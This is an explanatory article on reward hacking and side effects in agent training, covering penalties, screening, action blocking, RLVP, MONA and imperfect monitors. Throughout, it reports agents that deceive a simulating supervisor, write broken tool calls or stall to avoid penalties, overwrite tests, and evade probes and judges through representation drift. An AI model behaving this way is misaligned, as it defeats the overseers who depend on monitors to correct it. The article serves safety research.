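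Penalizing the step that caused the damage only works if the monitor can identify that step. A rule checker usually can, but a judge may choose the wrong one. Some damage has no single step to penalize, as when an agent moves a dataset to a temporary folder and later empties that folder.

Another option is to drop flagged rollouts, so that the agent learns only from the rest. *Steering RL Training*, a benchmark of interventions against reward hacking, calls this screening. Whether it works better than a penalty depends partly on the monitor's mistakes, which Wong and colleagues simulated by randomly flipping some of the correct labels.

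Even with perfect detection, dropping flagged rollouts can create an incentive to get flagged. In the table, a clean failure has an advantage of −0.5, while a flagged failure produces no update. Training therefore lowers the probability of clean failures but not of flagged ones, so the flagged behavior becomes relatively more common on tasks the agent is likely to fail.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes this happening in Composer, a coding model that the software company Cursor trains on interactions with its users. The trainer originally discarded examples with an invalid tool call, and Composer learned to write broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a negative reward. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. The paper doesn't report how common the behavior was, but the incentive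 is clear because a discarded example carried no penalty and an ordinary failure did. A flag meant to discourage damage therefore has to give a rollout a lower reward than an ordinary failure would receive.

### Blocking the action

Blocking an action prevents the damage, which matters if the agent is training on systems that people use. What the agent learns from being blocked depends on the training algorithm. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) analyses agents whose executed action can differ from the one they chose.

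Q-learning estimates the value of each action by assuming the agent can take the best action afterwards. This calculation ignores blocks, so the agent behaves as if nobody would intervene. Evolution strategies instead try out many versions of an agent and favor those that collect the most reward. Since blocks affect the total reward, the agent adapts to them. Sarsa estimates values from the next action instead of the best one. If it uses the action the agent chose, it ignores blocks as Q-learning does. If it uses the action that was executed, the agent anticipates blocks on its future actions but not on its current one.

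Langlois and Everitt tested these predictions in a small environment where the agent does a task either in a simulation or in reality. In both places it can complete the task honestly or earn one extra point by exploiting a flaw in the reward. Before a real attempt, a supervisor simulates the agent's behavior, and if the agent exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real attempt at a cost of 3 points. All 100 training runs gave the same results:

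| Algorithm | What the agent learned | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Sarsa with chosen actions | Attempt the real task and exploit the flaw everywhere | −3 |
| Sarsa with executed actions | Stay in the simulation and exploit the flaw there | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Behave honestly when simulated, then exploit the flaw in reality | 3 |

The agents that ignored the supervisor earned the least reward, but they made the flaw in the reward obvious. The agent that adapted most fully learned to deceive the supervisor. Ignoring modified actions also has a drawback. In another test, agents that ignored them drank whisky that made many of their later actions random, while agents that adapted avoided it.

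Langlois and Everitt didn't test GRPO, but it should behave more like evolution strategies because it reinforces whole rollouts according to their total reward, which includes the effect of any block. The harness also shows the model each refusal, so the agent can learn which commands get through. Langlois and Everitt cite an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to defeat a trained filter on its actions.

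Blocking an action doesn't necessarily remove the incentive to try it. Suppose the harness blocks 90 percent of attempts to delete the dataset, and a blocked agent can still clear the cache instead. A blocked attempt then loses no reward, while a successful one raises the expected reward by 0.3, so attempting the deletion yields 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 more expected reward than leaving the dataset alone. A small penalty λ for each block would reverse this. With the same false-flag rate of 5 percent, λ would have to exceed about 0.035, a tenth of what it needs to be without the block, provided that a mistaken block lowers the clean route's reward only by the penalty.

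### Normalizing the penalty and adjusting its weight

So far, λ has been in the same units as the outcome reward. That changes if the trainer divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, as the original GRPO does. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that when the trainer adds the penalty to the outcome reward before this division, raising the weight of one penalty also changes the relative influence of the task and any other penalties. They recommend normalizing each part separately and then combining them. For one penalty, with the weight on the outcome set to 1, this gives

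A_i = (R_i − mean R)/σ_R − λ · (C_i − mean C)/σ_C

R_i is the outcome reward of rollout i, and C_i is 1 if the monitor flagged that rollout and 0 otherwise. σ_R and σ_C are the standard deviations of R and C within the same group. *GDPO* (2026) normalizes rewards separately for a similar reason, to preserve distinctions that are lost when the trainer adds the rewards before normalizing.

Separate normalization makes rare flags count for much more. Suppose eight of sixteen rollouts succeed and the monitor flags one of the successes. With λ = 0.4 and no division, the flagged success has an advantage of +0.125. With separate normalization, the outcome contributes about +0.97 and the penalty −1.5, so the advantage is about −0.53 and training discourages the rollout. But a lone false flag on a clean success has the same effect. The incentive condition also becomes (d − f)λ/σ_C > g/σ_R, so a value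 of λ that worked without the division may be much too strong or too weak with it.

Girgis and colleagues also avoid choosing λ by hand. During training, they compare the measured violation rate with a target, such as 1 percent of rollouts, and adjust λ accordingly, much as Overman and Bayati do during use. They report that this method met its targets more reliably, without hurting task performance, in a small grid world, a driving benchmark and a mathematics task.

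With an imperfect monitor, though, the trainer measures flags instead of damage. If the monitor wrongly flags 5 percent of clean rollouts, even a harmless agent can't meet a 1 percent target, so λ keeps rising. In this method the task and penalty weights add up to 1, so the task weight shrinks. The only way to meet the target may then be to stop acting or to learn what the monitor misses.

### RLVP

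*RLVP* combines several of these ideas in language-model agents. It has one channel for the outcome and another for the path the agent took. In the path channel, a rule checker examines each action and the state before it. A violation, such as a destructive command, subtracts λ from that action's reward alone. A required step, such as reading a file before overwriting it, earns a credit. The trainer normalizes the channels separately before combining them, so that the outcome reward doesn't overwhelm a small number of path signals.

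The path channel is useful because of how group-relative training works. Let O be the outcome reward, Φ the path score and β its weight, so that the total reward is R = O + βΦ. The variance of the rewards within a group is then

Var(R) = Var(O) + β² Var(Φ) + 2β Cov(O, Φ)

If all rollouts fail or all succeed, O is the same for each, so the first and last terms are zero and only β² Var(Φ) remains. Suppose all four builds fail and two of the agents deleted the dataset. With a penalty of 0.4, the rewards are 0, −0.4, 0 and −0.4, so the clean rollouts have an advantage of +0.2 and the damaging ones −0.2. If all four builds pass, each reward is 1 higher and the advantages are the same. In either case, an outcome-only reward would give every rollout an advantage of zero, and the agent would learn nothing.

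An experiment on software bugs illustrates the first case. The bugs were so hard that an 8-billion-parameter model fixed essentially none of them. With outcome-only reward, the model took about 1.5 productive actions, such as editing a file or running a test, per episode throughout training. With the path channel, that number rose to 6.5 in one training run and 11.4 in another, though the model still didn't fix the bugs. Some of the increase occurred because the path channel directly rewards edits and test runs. But the habits it penalizes, such as repeating a failed command, also became less common.

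The most relevant test for side effects used TerminalBench, where an agent issues real shell commands. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B five times with each reward.

| Average result | With the harm penalty | Outcome-only |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per episode | 0.66 | 3.71 |
| Task success | 0.097 | 0.122 |
| Productive actions per episode | About 13 | About 4 |

Violations fell by more than 80 percent, a drop much larger than the variation between runs. The agent also did more productive work, so it hadn't simply stopped acting.

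The difference between the success figures is well within the variation between runs, but both are so low that the test can't show whether the penalty would reduce success in an agent that usually completes its tasks. RLVP acknowledges that its strongest result on realistic tasks comes from a model that rarely succeeds. Its other experiments on penalties also use fairly small models, mostly with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and at most 30 billion.

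The violation count is also limited because it uses the same kind of rule the agent trained on. It shows that the agent learned to avoid the listed commands, but an agent can destroy a file in other ways, such as by overwriting it. A rule against forced deletion would also penalize an agent for clearing the cache. The researchers wrote the rules by hand using their knowledge of the domain, so the results don't show how well a penalty works against damage that nobody anticipated.

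On a set of simpler administration and customer-service tasks, the full method kept success high while nearly eliminating violations. In the figure showing these results, the banner gives three training runs but the caption gives five. This discrepancy doesn't affect the TerminalBench result, but it makes the reported variation harder to trust. One of the two authors works at Pine AI, which sells an agent that makes phone calls for its users and so has a commercial interest in the method. According to the acknowledgements, a coding agent ran the experiments and wrote the paper under the authors' direction. Independent replication would be especially valuable here.

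### The inaction trap

If a penalty is the agent's only reason to change, the easiest way to improve its score may be to stop acting, which RLVP calls the inaction trap. Its four design rules are largely meant to prevent this:

1. Penalize specific actions that a program can verify, and never a lack of progress.
2. Keep the outcome reward as the agent's main reason to act.
3. Give a credit for the action the agent should have taken instead.
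4. Make sure the agent sometimes takes that action during training, and choose a target that it can't fake.

The evidence for the second rule comes from theorem proving. The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a penalty for each proof step that produced an error, but no outcome reward or credit for progress. Success fell to essentially zero in all three training runs. Adding the credit for progress completely prevented the collapse in one run, but not in the other two. The penalty was unusually harsh because errors are a normal part of finding a proof, whereas an agent with a full disk never needs to delete the dataset.

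In tests of the third rule, removing the credit made learning slower and less stable. The fourth rule matters when the agent never discovers the right behavior by itself. In one task, writing to a protected file silently failed unless the agent had first read an access file and requested permission. The agent never read the access file, so a credit had nothing to reinforce, and every method based on reward alone failed. A single demonstration raised the success rate to 100 percent.

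RLVP also argues that judges don't satisfy the fourth rule because they are too easy to game. In a test with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, a judge built from the same model found every violation that the rule checker found, and 94 percent of its flags were correct. Agents trained on the judge's verdicts never completed the task, while those trained on the rule checker's had an average success rate of 33 percent over three runs. RLVP describes the rule checker as decisive in every run, but the standard deviation of 0.47 suggests that one run succeeded completely and the other two failed. These results are too little evidence to rule out judges in general.

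Keeping the outcome reward makes inaction less attractive but doesn't always prevent it. An idle agent earns 0 and avoids every flag, while an agent on the clean route earns s − fλ on average. Acting cleanly is therefore the best choice only if

g/(d − f) < λ < s/f

With s = 0.5 and the earlier monitor, λ can be between about 0.35 and 10. If the clean route succeeds only 1 percent of the time, λ has to be below 0.2, so no value satisfies both conditions. In that case, a developer could start with easier tasks, reduce the number of false flags or add a credit for useful steps.

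Partial inaction is harder to spot. Barnes also trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the cyberattack reward, which subtracts 0.1 points for every step and has no penalty for failing to stop the attack. The trained model took protective measures in 75 percent of episodes, but it took at least one wrong measure in 70 percent and submitted a final report in only 25 percent. Barnes concludes that the model learned to act less often but not more accurately. He gives no figures for the same model before training, so it's unclear how much of this the reward caused.

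Composer developed a similar habit with real users. Part of its reward depended on its edits, and it learned to put off risky ones by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Asking is often right when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward limited how often Composer did it. According to Jackson and colleagues, the rate of editing would have fallen sharply if Cursor hadn't noticed the trend and changed the reward. Counting only bad edits would have made this look like an improvement, so a developer who penalizes damage also needs to track how often the agent does the work.

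## Rewarding an evaluator's forecast of consequences

A penalty for damage has to offset the credit that a passing build gives to every earlier action, including the deletion of a dataset. Another approach prevents the deletion from getting that credit by having an evaluator score each action by how useful it expects the action to be, and training on this forecast instead of the later results. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, develops a version of this called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The evaluator considers an action's future consequences when scoring it, but training optimizes each action only for its immediate reward. In a post about the method, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah trace the idea to Paul Christiano's earlier proposals for "approval-directed agents".

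### The two objectives

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the best action a_i in state s_i is the one that maximizes

r(s_i, a_i) + E[ Σ_{j>i} γ^(j−i) · r(s_j, a_j) ]

The first term is the reward for the current step. The second is the expected sum of all later rewards, discounted by γ. MONA removes the sum and adds the evaluator's approval:

r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)

Here r^I is the immediate reward, and r^A is the approval, the evaluator's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The trainer cuts each rollout into one-step episodes, adds the approval to each step's reward and runs the usual algorithm.

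Suppose the agent with the full disk first makes room and then runs the build. Deleting the dataset raises the chance of a passing build from 50 to 80 percent, as before. The evaluator reads the folder listing and gives 0.6 for clearing the cache and 0.4 for deleting the dataset. If γ is 1, the two methods value the agent's choice as follows:

| Choice | Approval | Expected reward from the build | Ordinary objective | MONA |
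|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the cache | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Delete the dataset | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.4 |

Given the same scores, ordinary reinforcement learning favors deleting the dataset, while MONA favors clearing the cache. To discourage the deletion under ordinary reinforcement learning, a penalty would have to outweigh the 0.3 that the agent gains from it. Under MONA, the evaluator only has to prefer clearing the cache.

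The ordinary column also shows why scoring individual steps isn't enough. David Lindner, one of the researchers behind MONA, told Daniel Filan in an interview that "process supervision" now typically means rewarding each step but still optimizing the sum of the rewards. A step that looks slightly worse can then still be reinforced if it leads to higher rewards later.

### Plans over several steps, and hacks within one

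Farquhar and colleagues define a multi-step reward hack as an undesired strategy in which at least two steps are each necessary for the high reward. For example, an agent might add the dataset's folder to a list of temporary folders and later run a routine cleanup that empties every folder on the list. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the edit credit for the space that the cleanup frees. Under MONA, the edit receives only its immediate reward and approval. An evaluator that doesn't recognize the plan may still see no use for the edit and score it below an obviously helpful action, so training would discourage it.

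Farquhar and colleagues prove a formal version of this. An agent has a control incentive over something if it could earn more reward by controlling it directly. This requires a causal chain from the agent's action, through that thing, to a reward the agent is optimizing. Such chains run through every later state and reward in ordinary reinforcement learning, but only through the current state, the immediate reward and the approval in MONA. The agent therefore gains nothing by making later approval easier to get, but it gains by influencing the approval of its current action.

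The theorem describes what training rewards, which doesn't determine what the agent will do. Each step of a harmful plan might happen to look best to the evaluator. A model might also acquire goals elsewhere in its training and choose an action that commits it to pursuing them later.

Hacks within a single step still get as much reward as before. If the agent writes one script that deletes the dataset and runs the build, the build's reward arrives in the same step as the deletion, so MONA no longer separates them. Developers therefore have to choose the size of a step. Lindner advises using the largest step in which the model can't cause catastrophic harm or set up a plan that people couldn't recover from. This may be impossible for file deletion, since one short command can destroy the only copy of something. Backups and restricted permissions would still be necessary.

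### Three experiments

The experiments gave ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA the same feedback, so that they differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

In the first environment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model read a programming problem, wrote ten tests for it and then wrote a program. A judge scored the tests for validity and correctness, but its instructions did not mention coverage. The program's reward was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus a penalty for length. The researchers trained on 649 problems, kept 500 for evaluation and ran each method ten times.

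After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, every test used a list already in order, so a program that returned its input unchanged passed them all. The MONA agent's program called Python's sorting function. The ordinary agent earned more of the training reward than the MONA agent, but its programs did worse on reliable tests not used in training.

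The setup was somewhat artificial because the model could already solve such problems. The prompt therefore told it to be a "bad programmer", which gave it room to improve but may have changed what it tried. The judge may also have helped more than its instructions suggest. Lindner told Filan that the judge probably had some preference for comprehensive tests, and that the team never tried rewarding correctness alone. If trivial and thorough tests had received the same score, MONA would have given the agent no reason to prefer one over the other.

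The agent also sometimes hacked the reward within one step by writing a program that listed the expected answer to each test. The length penalty removed the incentive to do this, and MONA did not help prevent it.

In the second environment, the model summarized a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The applicant's nationality predicted the correct decision in this artificial data, but a judge penalized summaries that revealed it. After ordinary reinforcement learning, nationality influenced the decisions even though the judge found almost nothing to penalize. After training with MONA, nationality did not influence the decisions, and the model decided about as well as it could have without that information.

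The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a 4×4 grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for each step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the agent is supposed to score once. It can instead block the camera's view with a box and then push both boxes in. The researchers calculated the approval from how well a correctly behaving agent would do from each position.

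With this approval, an agent optimized one step at a time did not block the camera, while agents optimized over longer horizons learned to. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task reliably. Even with large errors, agents trained with some horizons performed well without hacking, but a developer who didn't know what the hack looked like couldn't tell which horizons those were. In another test, training began with an agent that always blocked the camera, and MONA removed the habit. Because this agent already used the hack, MONA could not have worked by steering it away from discovering the hack. The result is therefore useful evidence that MONA changes what training rewards.

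The approval in the grid came from an agent that already solved the task as intended, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone could obtain approval this good for a harder task. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced it with approval learned from examples. Two small classifiers estimated the probabilities that an action belonged to intended behavior and to a hack, and the approval was the difference between them.

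| Training method | Hacked the reward | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, calculated approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The top two rows are a weak replication because Heath took them from Google DeepMind's released results instead of repeating the full training. For the last row, Heath trained the agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most settings only once. An agent that rarely completes the task has little opportunity to hack it, as Heath acknowledges, so the zero is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

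Lindner said the team had hoped for realistic demonstrations but hadn't achieved them, partly because the language-model agents available at the time explored too poorly to train. The two language-model environments have two steps each, whereas a coding agent may take hundreds.

### What the evaluator may look at

The evaluator has to base its approval on how good an action seems, without checking what it led to. It can spend as long as it likes on the forecast, and could commission a research project or ask a panel of experts. Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of methods, listed here from roughly the safest to the least safe.

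| How the evaluator scores an action | In the disk example |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether it would help if the evaluator finished the task itself | Approves a deletion that fits a cleanup it could carry out |
| Predicts how useful it is, assuming the agent continues | Approves a deletion if it can see why it helps |
| Relies on a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market | Asks forecasters whether the build will pass |
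| Finishes the task itself and scores the result | Takes over after the deletion and runs the build |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulation | Watches the agent continue on a copy of the machine |
| Uses the real final result | Waits for the real build, which is ordinary reinforcement learning |

Methods further down the table give the agent more freedom to find good strategies that the evaluator wouldn't have thought of, but they also let hacks return more easily. The researchers demonstrated this with the loan task. Instead of judging the summary, they had an unchanged copy of the model make a decision from it and rewarded the summary if the decision was correct. The agent learned to write summaries that swayed the copy, and nationality affected the decisions again.

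The ban on outcomes needn't cover immediate results. In the comments on the post by Farquhar and colleagues, Shah recommended letting the evaluator of a computer-using agent see the direct result of each action, because this seems safe and would prevent many simple errors. In the full-disk example, the evaluator could see which files a command had removed. The immediate reward could also include a comparison of snapshots taken just before and after the command.

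### Harms and benefits nobody foresaw

Suppose the dataset is in a folder called "export_tmp" and nothing on the machine suggests that anyone needs it. The evaluator approves the deletion, and training reinforces it. If a colleague reports the loss a week later, lowering the action's score in response would turn the forecast-based reward into an outcome reward.

Suppose the agent notices that an obscure background service keeps filling the disk with duplicate files, and stops the service. The evaluator can't identify a reason to stop it and gives a low score. Training then discourages the fix, even though it works and the build passes. An outcome-only reward would have reinforced the fix, but it would also have reinforced the deletion in "export_tmp".

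The case for using a forecast is stronger when the consequences arrive late. It isn't practical to delay training for months to find out whether someone misses a deleted file, so any reward that covers such harm has to include a forecast of it. The forecast will be noisy, and if the evaluator rates two similar actions separately, the errors may be larger than the real difference between them. It helps to ask the evaluator which action is better and by how much, because errors that affect both ratings equally cancel out.

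An evaluator can also learn from earlier mistakes. After the colleague's complaint, it might reasonably become more careful about folders with "tmp" in the name. But past outcomes then influence future approval, and the evaluator can learn bad lessons from them too. If builds pass more often after a certain cleanup script runs, the evaluator may start approving the script for that reason, without knowing that it works by deleting the files that the failing tests need. An evaluator that didn't learn from experience would avoid this problem, but it would have to reject many actions that people know are useful even though they can't explain why.

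### How far an agent can surpass its evaluator

Because approval comes from the evaluator, the evaluator's foresight limits what the agent can learn, though less than imitation would. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the reward an expert could expect to collect after each action, an agent trained perfectly with MONA gets at least as much reward as the expert. At every step it can choose the best available action, including one the expert wouldn't have thought of. The proof assumes exact approval and counts only the specified reward, so it doesn't establish that the result is safe. Lindner gave an everyday reason for optimism, saying that he often recognizes good research proposals he wouldn't have come up with himself.

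Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this drawback with "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. They argue that MONA would have had great difficulty learning the move, which baffled experts and turned out to be brilliant. Filan thought this was a poor example because Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. He found some opening moves discovered by Go programs more convincing, because a person may have to look ten moves ahead to understand them. He suggested training a Go program on a strong amateur's judgment and measuring how far it surpasses that player. This would help show how restrictive the limit is, although he noted that such training takes a lot of computing power.

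A developer can raise the limit by giving the evaluator more time, better tools or an explanation from the agent, although a persuasive explanation can mislead the evaluator.

Whether the limit matters depends on the task. If an agent misses a clever way to free disk space, its user loses a few minutes, which is worth it to keep the dataset. In Go, where the rules define winning exactly, the same restriction rules out strong moves and adds almost no safety. Farquhar and colleagues recommend MONA mainly where developers can't trust either their measure of the outcome or their ability to judge the steps. In January 2025, they advised against using it on the systems of the time, which they thought had limited potential for harm.

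### Gaming the forecast

A reader of the post asked whether MONA would produce actions that look good to the evaluator but don't accomplish anything. Shah replied that an evaluator who sees the history of the rollout can recover from its own mistakes. If it wrongly approves a click on a restaurant's menu when the agent should be booking a table, at the next step it can approve going back. He expected an agent trained this way to be inefficient but still useful.

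This addresses occasional mistakes better than consistent ones. If the evaluator always approves deleting files that the agent describes as temporary, training will reinforce that description wherever it appears. The agent doesn't need to intend any deception, because training selects for whatever scores well.

The forecast can also be wrong in a way that rewards a long-term plan. Filan put to Lindner an argument by Richard Ngo, who imagined an AI writing a book. The evaluator reads the opening paragraph, predicts that the finished book will sell well and approves, without realizing that it will sell well as propaganda. Filan concluded that the danger lies with evaluators who know a moderate amount, because they foresee the success but not how it comes about, and so reward the plan. An evaluator that doesn't foresee the success has no reason to approve the plan, and one that foresees how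 the book will succeed will reject it.

Lindner agreed that this could happen but thought it unlikely, since the evaluator would have to predict the result very well and still miss that the steps leading to it were bad. For side effects, that combination seems fairly common. If the agent tells a cleanup tool to free 5 gigabytes, it is easy to predict that the tool will free the space and the build will probably pass, but much harder to predict which files the tool will delete. The evaluator could withhold approval until the agent has run the tool in a mode that only lists the files it would delete, and then judge the list.

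## What agents learn from a monitor that makes mistakes

When a monitor's judgments are part of the reward, the pattern of its mistakes matters as well as their number. Training can select for a kind of action that the monitor misjudges every time, whereas the same number of random mistakes favors no kind of action over another. The monitor's accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between these cases.

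### Random and systematic errors

Suppose that two monitors each catch 90 percent of the rollouts in which the agent with the full disk deletes the dataset, and each wrongly flags 5 percent of clean rollouts. One monitor misses deletions purely by chance. The other catches every deletion by the agent's usual method and none by a rare method, which accounts for a tenth of deletions. As before, the build passes 80 percent of the time after a deletion and 50 percent otherwise. With a penalty of 0.4, the expected rewards are:

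| What the agent does | Random errors | Systematic errors |
|---|---|---|
| Clears only the cache | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Deletes the dataset by the usual method | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Deletes the dataset by the rare method | 0.44 | 0.80 |

When the monitor's errors are random, clean work earns the most reward, so training favours it. But if the monitor systematically misses one rare method of deletion, that method earns the most. Training then makes it more common, and the detection rate falls even though the monitor is unchanged. Once half of all deletions use that method, the monitor catches only 50 percent of deletions.

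The incentive condition derived earlier, (d − f)λ > g, therefore has to hold for each method separately:

(d_k − f)λ > g

Here d_k is the detection rate for method k. If the monitor never catches a method that gains the agent something, no penalty is large enough to deter it. The agent only has to try the rare method often enough for training to reinforce it.

### Real monitors and simulated ones

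Wong and colleagues compared the two kinds of error by training Qwen3-4B in the three environments described earlier, where the model can overwrite tests, go along with a patient's mistaken diagnosis or invent facts for a biography. They ran each setting ten times with different random seeds, which changed the order of the training data. Training lasted 400 steps, or 200 for biographies, and the model wrote no chain of thought. A run counted as hacked if hacks outnumbered correct answers, or if the model's accuracy fell to less than half its level before training.

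Most of the experiments used the programming environment, where the model hacked in all ten runs without a monitor. The researchers tried a probe trained to recognise deception in unrelated text, and a judge, the much larger Qwen3 235B. The judge's prompt described reward hacking in general terms without mentioning the loophole. The penalty for each flag equalled the reward for a correct solution. The model still hacked in most runs, and the trained models solved far fewer problems than models trained without the loophole.

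The researchers then simulated imperfect monitors by randomly flipping 10, 30 or 50 percent of the true labels. The simulated monitors with 90 and 70 percent accuracy matched or beat the probe and the judge at preventing hacks and at preserving the model's ability to solve problems. Before training, the probe was 76 percent accurate and the judge 86 percent.

Accuracy alone is a crude basis for this comparison because it combines missed hacks with false flags, which the incentive condition treats separately. The simulated 70 percent monitor wrongly flags 30 percent of honest answers, while the judge wrongly flagged 3.5 percent.

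### What the incentive condition predicts

In the programming environment, a correct solution earns 3 points and code that compiles earns 0.5. A successful hack earns the same 3.5 points as a correct solution. With a penalty of 3, the expected rewards are

hack: 3.5 − 3d

honest attempt: 0.5 + 3s − 3f

where s is the share of problems the model solves honestly. Honesty pays better when

d − f > 1 − s

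Wong and colleagues put s at about 0.35 when hacking breaks out, so d − f must exceed 0.65. The simulated monitor with 90 percent accuracy meets this condition, since 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A hack then earns 0.8 points on average and an honest attempt earns 1.25. With 70 percent accuracy, d − f is only 0.4, and a hack earns 1.4 points on average while an honest attempt earns 0.65.

The same calculation works for the real monitors, using the rates that the researchers measured before training:

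| Monitor | Detection rate | False-flag rate | d − f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 as judge | 87% | 5% | 0.82 |
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash as judge | 84% | 11% | 0.73 |
| Qwen3 235B as judge | 67% | 4% | 0.64 |
| GLM 5.1 as judge | 67% | 4% | 0.63 |
| Probe | 51% | 10% | 0.41 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 0.40 |

The probe started well below 0.65 and the Qwen3 235B judge just below it, so both would probably have left some incentive to hack even if their error rates had stayed the same. This explains only part of their failure, because the simulated 70 percent monitor has a much lower d − f than the judge and did at least as well.

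The results for GLM 5.1 support the same conclusion. Its rates before training were almost the same as Qwen3 235B's, but models trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4 percent of problems, compared with 12.7 percent for those trained against Qwen3 235B. The important measure is how much of the detection rate remains after training, which the figures from before training don't show.

GRPO compares attempts at the same problem, so the condition applies to each problem separately, not to the average solve rate. On a problem the model never solves, s is 0, so d − f would have to exceed 1, which is impossible. Against the simulated 90 percent monitor, a hack on such a problem earns 0.8 points on average and an honest failure earns 0.2. Training can therefore reinforce hacking on hard problems even when honest attempts earn more reward on average across all problems.

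*Steering RL Training* (December 2025), an earlier benchmark by the same researchers, fits the condition less well. It used a similar programming environment. Hacking exceeded 20 percent in only one of the runs with a penalty, which used a simulated monitor with 90 percent accuracy. No run with the 70 percent monitor reached that level, although under the condition hacking should have been more likely there. This may be chance, since each setting had only three runs. The runs also lasted only 200 steps, and the condition compares the rewards for two behaviours but doesn't predict how soon the model will discover the one with the higher reward. Before training, Qwen3-4B attempted the hack in only 0.09 percent of its responses.

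### How far the monitors degraded

A model can get past a probe by producing hacks that the probe would have missed from the start, or by changing its internal activations so that the probe gives the same text a lower score. To measure the second effect, Wong and colleagues ran the same responses through the trained and original models and compared the probe's scores. They call the difference representation drift.

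In every run with a probe penalty, the model first learned hacks that the probe already missed, and its activations shifted later. By the end, the shift averaged −0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1 (95 percent confidence interval −0.37 to −0.12). An ordinary penalty caused this shift even though the training algorithm had no access to the probe's inner workings. The shift was largest around the layer that the probe read.

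A probe trained on hacks from the same environment did better. The researchers collected these hacks from three unmonitored runs, then repeated those runs with the new probe. No hacking broke out and the activations didn't drift. With seven new orderings of the data, the probe still suppressed hacking, but the drift was −0.32, which means the probe was becoming less reliable even while it appeared to work.

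This can happen without any hacking. In one run, a very sensitive probe flagged about 60 percent of responses at the start, all of them mistakenly. The model never hacked, and by the end its responses drew almost no flags, so a developer watching only the outputs would have considered the run a success. But when the researchers tested the probe on known hacks, its detection rate had fallen from 89 to 48 percent. In learning to avoid false flags, the model had apparently also learned to avoid much of what the probe relied on to recognise real hacks.

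Judges also became less accurate over the first three runs. The accuracy of the Qwen3 235B judge fell by 43 percent, and that of three other judges not used in those runs fell by 30 to 34 percent on the same responses. A second judge therefore gives less protection than a fully independent one would, because language models seem to share many of their weaknesses.

More capable judges generally lost less accuracy during training, which led to less hacking and better solutions. This evidence is encouraging but limited to four judges in one environment. Letting the judge reason before its verdict made Qwen3 235B more accurate at the end of training but GLM 5.1 less accurate.

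### How hard to push

If the penalty is weak, hacking still increases the model's reward. Strengthening it gives the model more reason to learn to evade the monitor instead of doing the task. Wong and colleagues measured the penalty's relative strength by dividing the average penalty by the rest of the reward during the first 20 steps, before hacking emerged. They varied the size of the penalty, the monitor's sensitivity, and whether the penalty was fixed or proportional to the monitor's score.

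Settings where the monitor made up more of the reward had less hacking (a correlation of −0.65). With probes, they also had more drift, but this correlation was much weaker (−0.24). When penalties were small or infrequent, the model hacked despite them and had no need to evade detection.

The strongest setting used a proportional penalty at double the usual weight. In 40 percent of those runs, the model stopped solving problems and gave wrong answers that received little or no penalty, which resembles the inaction trap. A proportional penalty lowers the reward for almost every response, so if it is large enough, the model can get more reward by lowering the monitor's score than by solving the problem.

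Screening, which drops flagged responses, applies less pressure. It caused no drift with probes, probably because dropping a response doesn't push the model away from whatever raised the probe's score. In some runs, the model still learned hacks that the probe had missed from the start. Screening did not help with judges.

Even screening with perfect labels failed in four of ten runs. The labels counted a response as a hack only if it overwrote the tests and its solution was wrong. Responses that overwrote the tests but solved the problem stayed in training, as did failed attempts at the hack. The model therefore kept learning to overwrite tests and was not penalized when its solution was wrong. The same could happen if a monitor dropped rollouts in which the agent deleted something valuable but kept those in which it deleted carelessly and happened to destroy nothing valuable.

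*Steering RL Training* had already found that penalties prevented hacking better than screening did. With the same number of runs for each method, hacking exceeded 20 percent in four screening runs and one penalty run. At the same monitor accuracy, screening preserved about 2.3 percentage points more of the model's programming ability, because a false flag removed a good response instead of punishing it.

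A penalty based on a probe prevented hacking in all three of those earlier runs, but hacking occurred in most of the later runs with a probe penalty. The main difference is probably the probe's training data. The earlier probe was trained on hacks of the same kind, and the later one on unrelated deception. The later paper recommends screening when the monitor is a probe, mainly to avoid drift, which the earlier benchmark didn't measure. A developer who wants the probe to keep working after training therefore has reason to prefer screening, though one who cares only about suppressing the behaviour in this training run might still prefer a penalty.

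### Easier tasks and better designs

Wong and colleagues also varied the difficulty of the problems. On the standard set, the model began with a success rate of about 20 percent, and all unmonitored runs hacked. On an easier set of the same size, it began at 49 percent, and only 60 percent of runs hacked. Hacking also started about 70 steps later on average. Extending the easy runs from 400 to 800 steps had almost no effect on how many hacked, so the easier problems did more than delay hacking.

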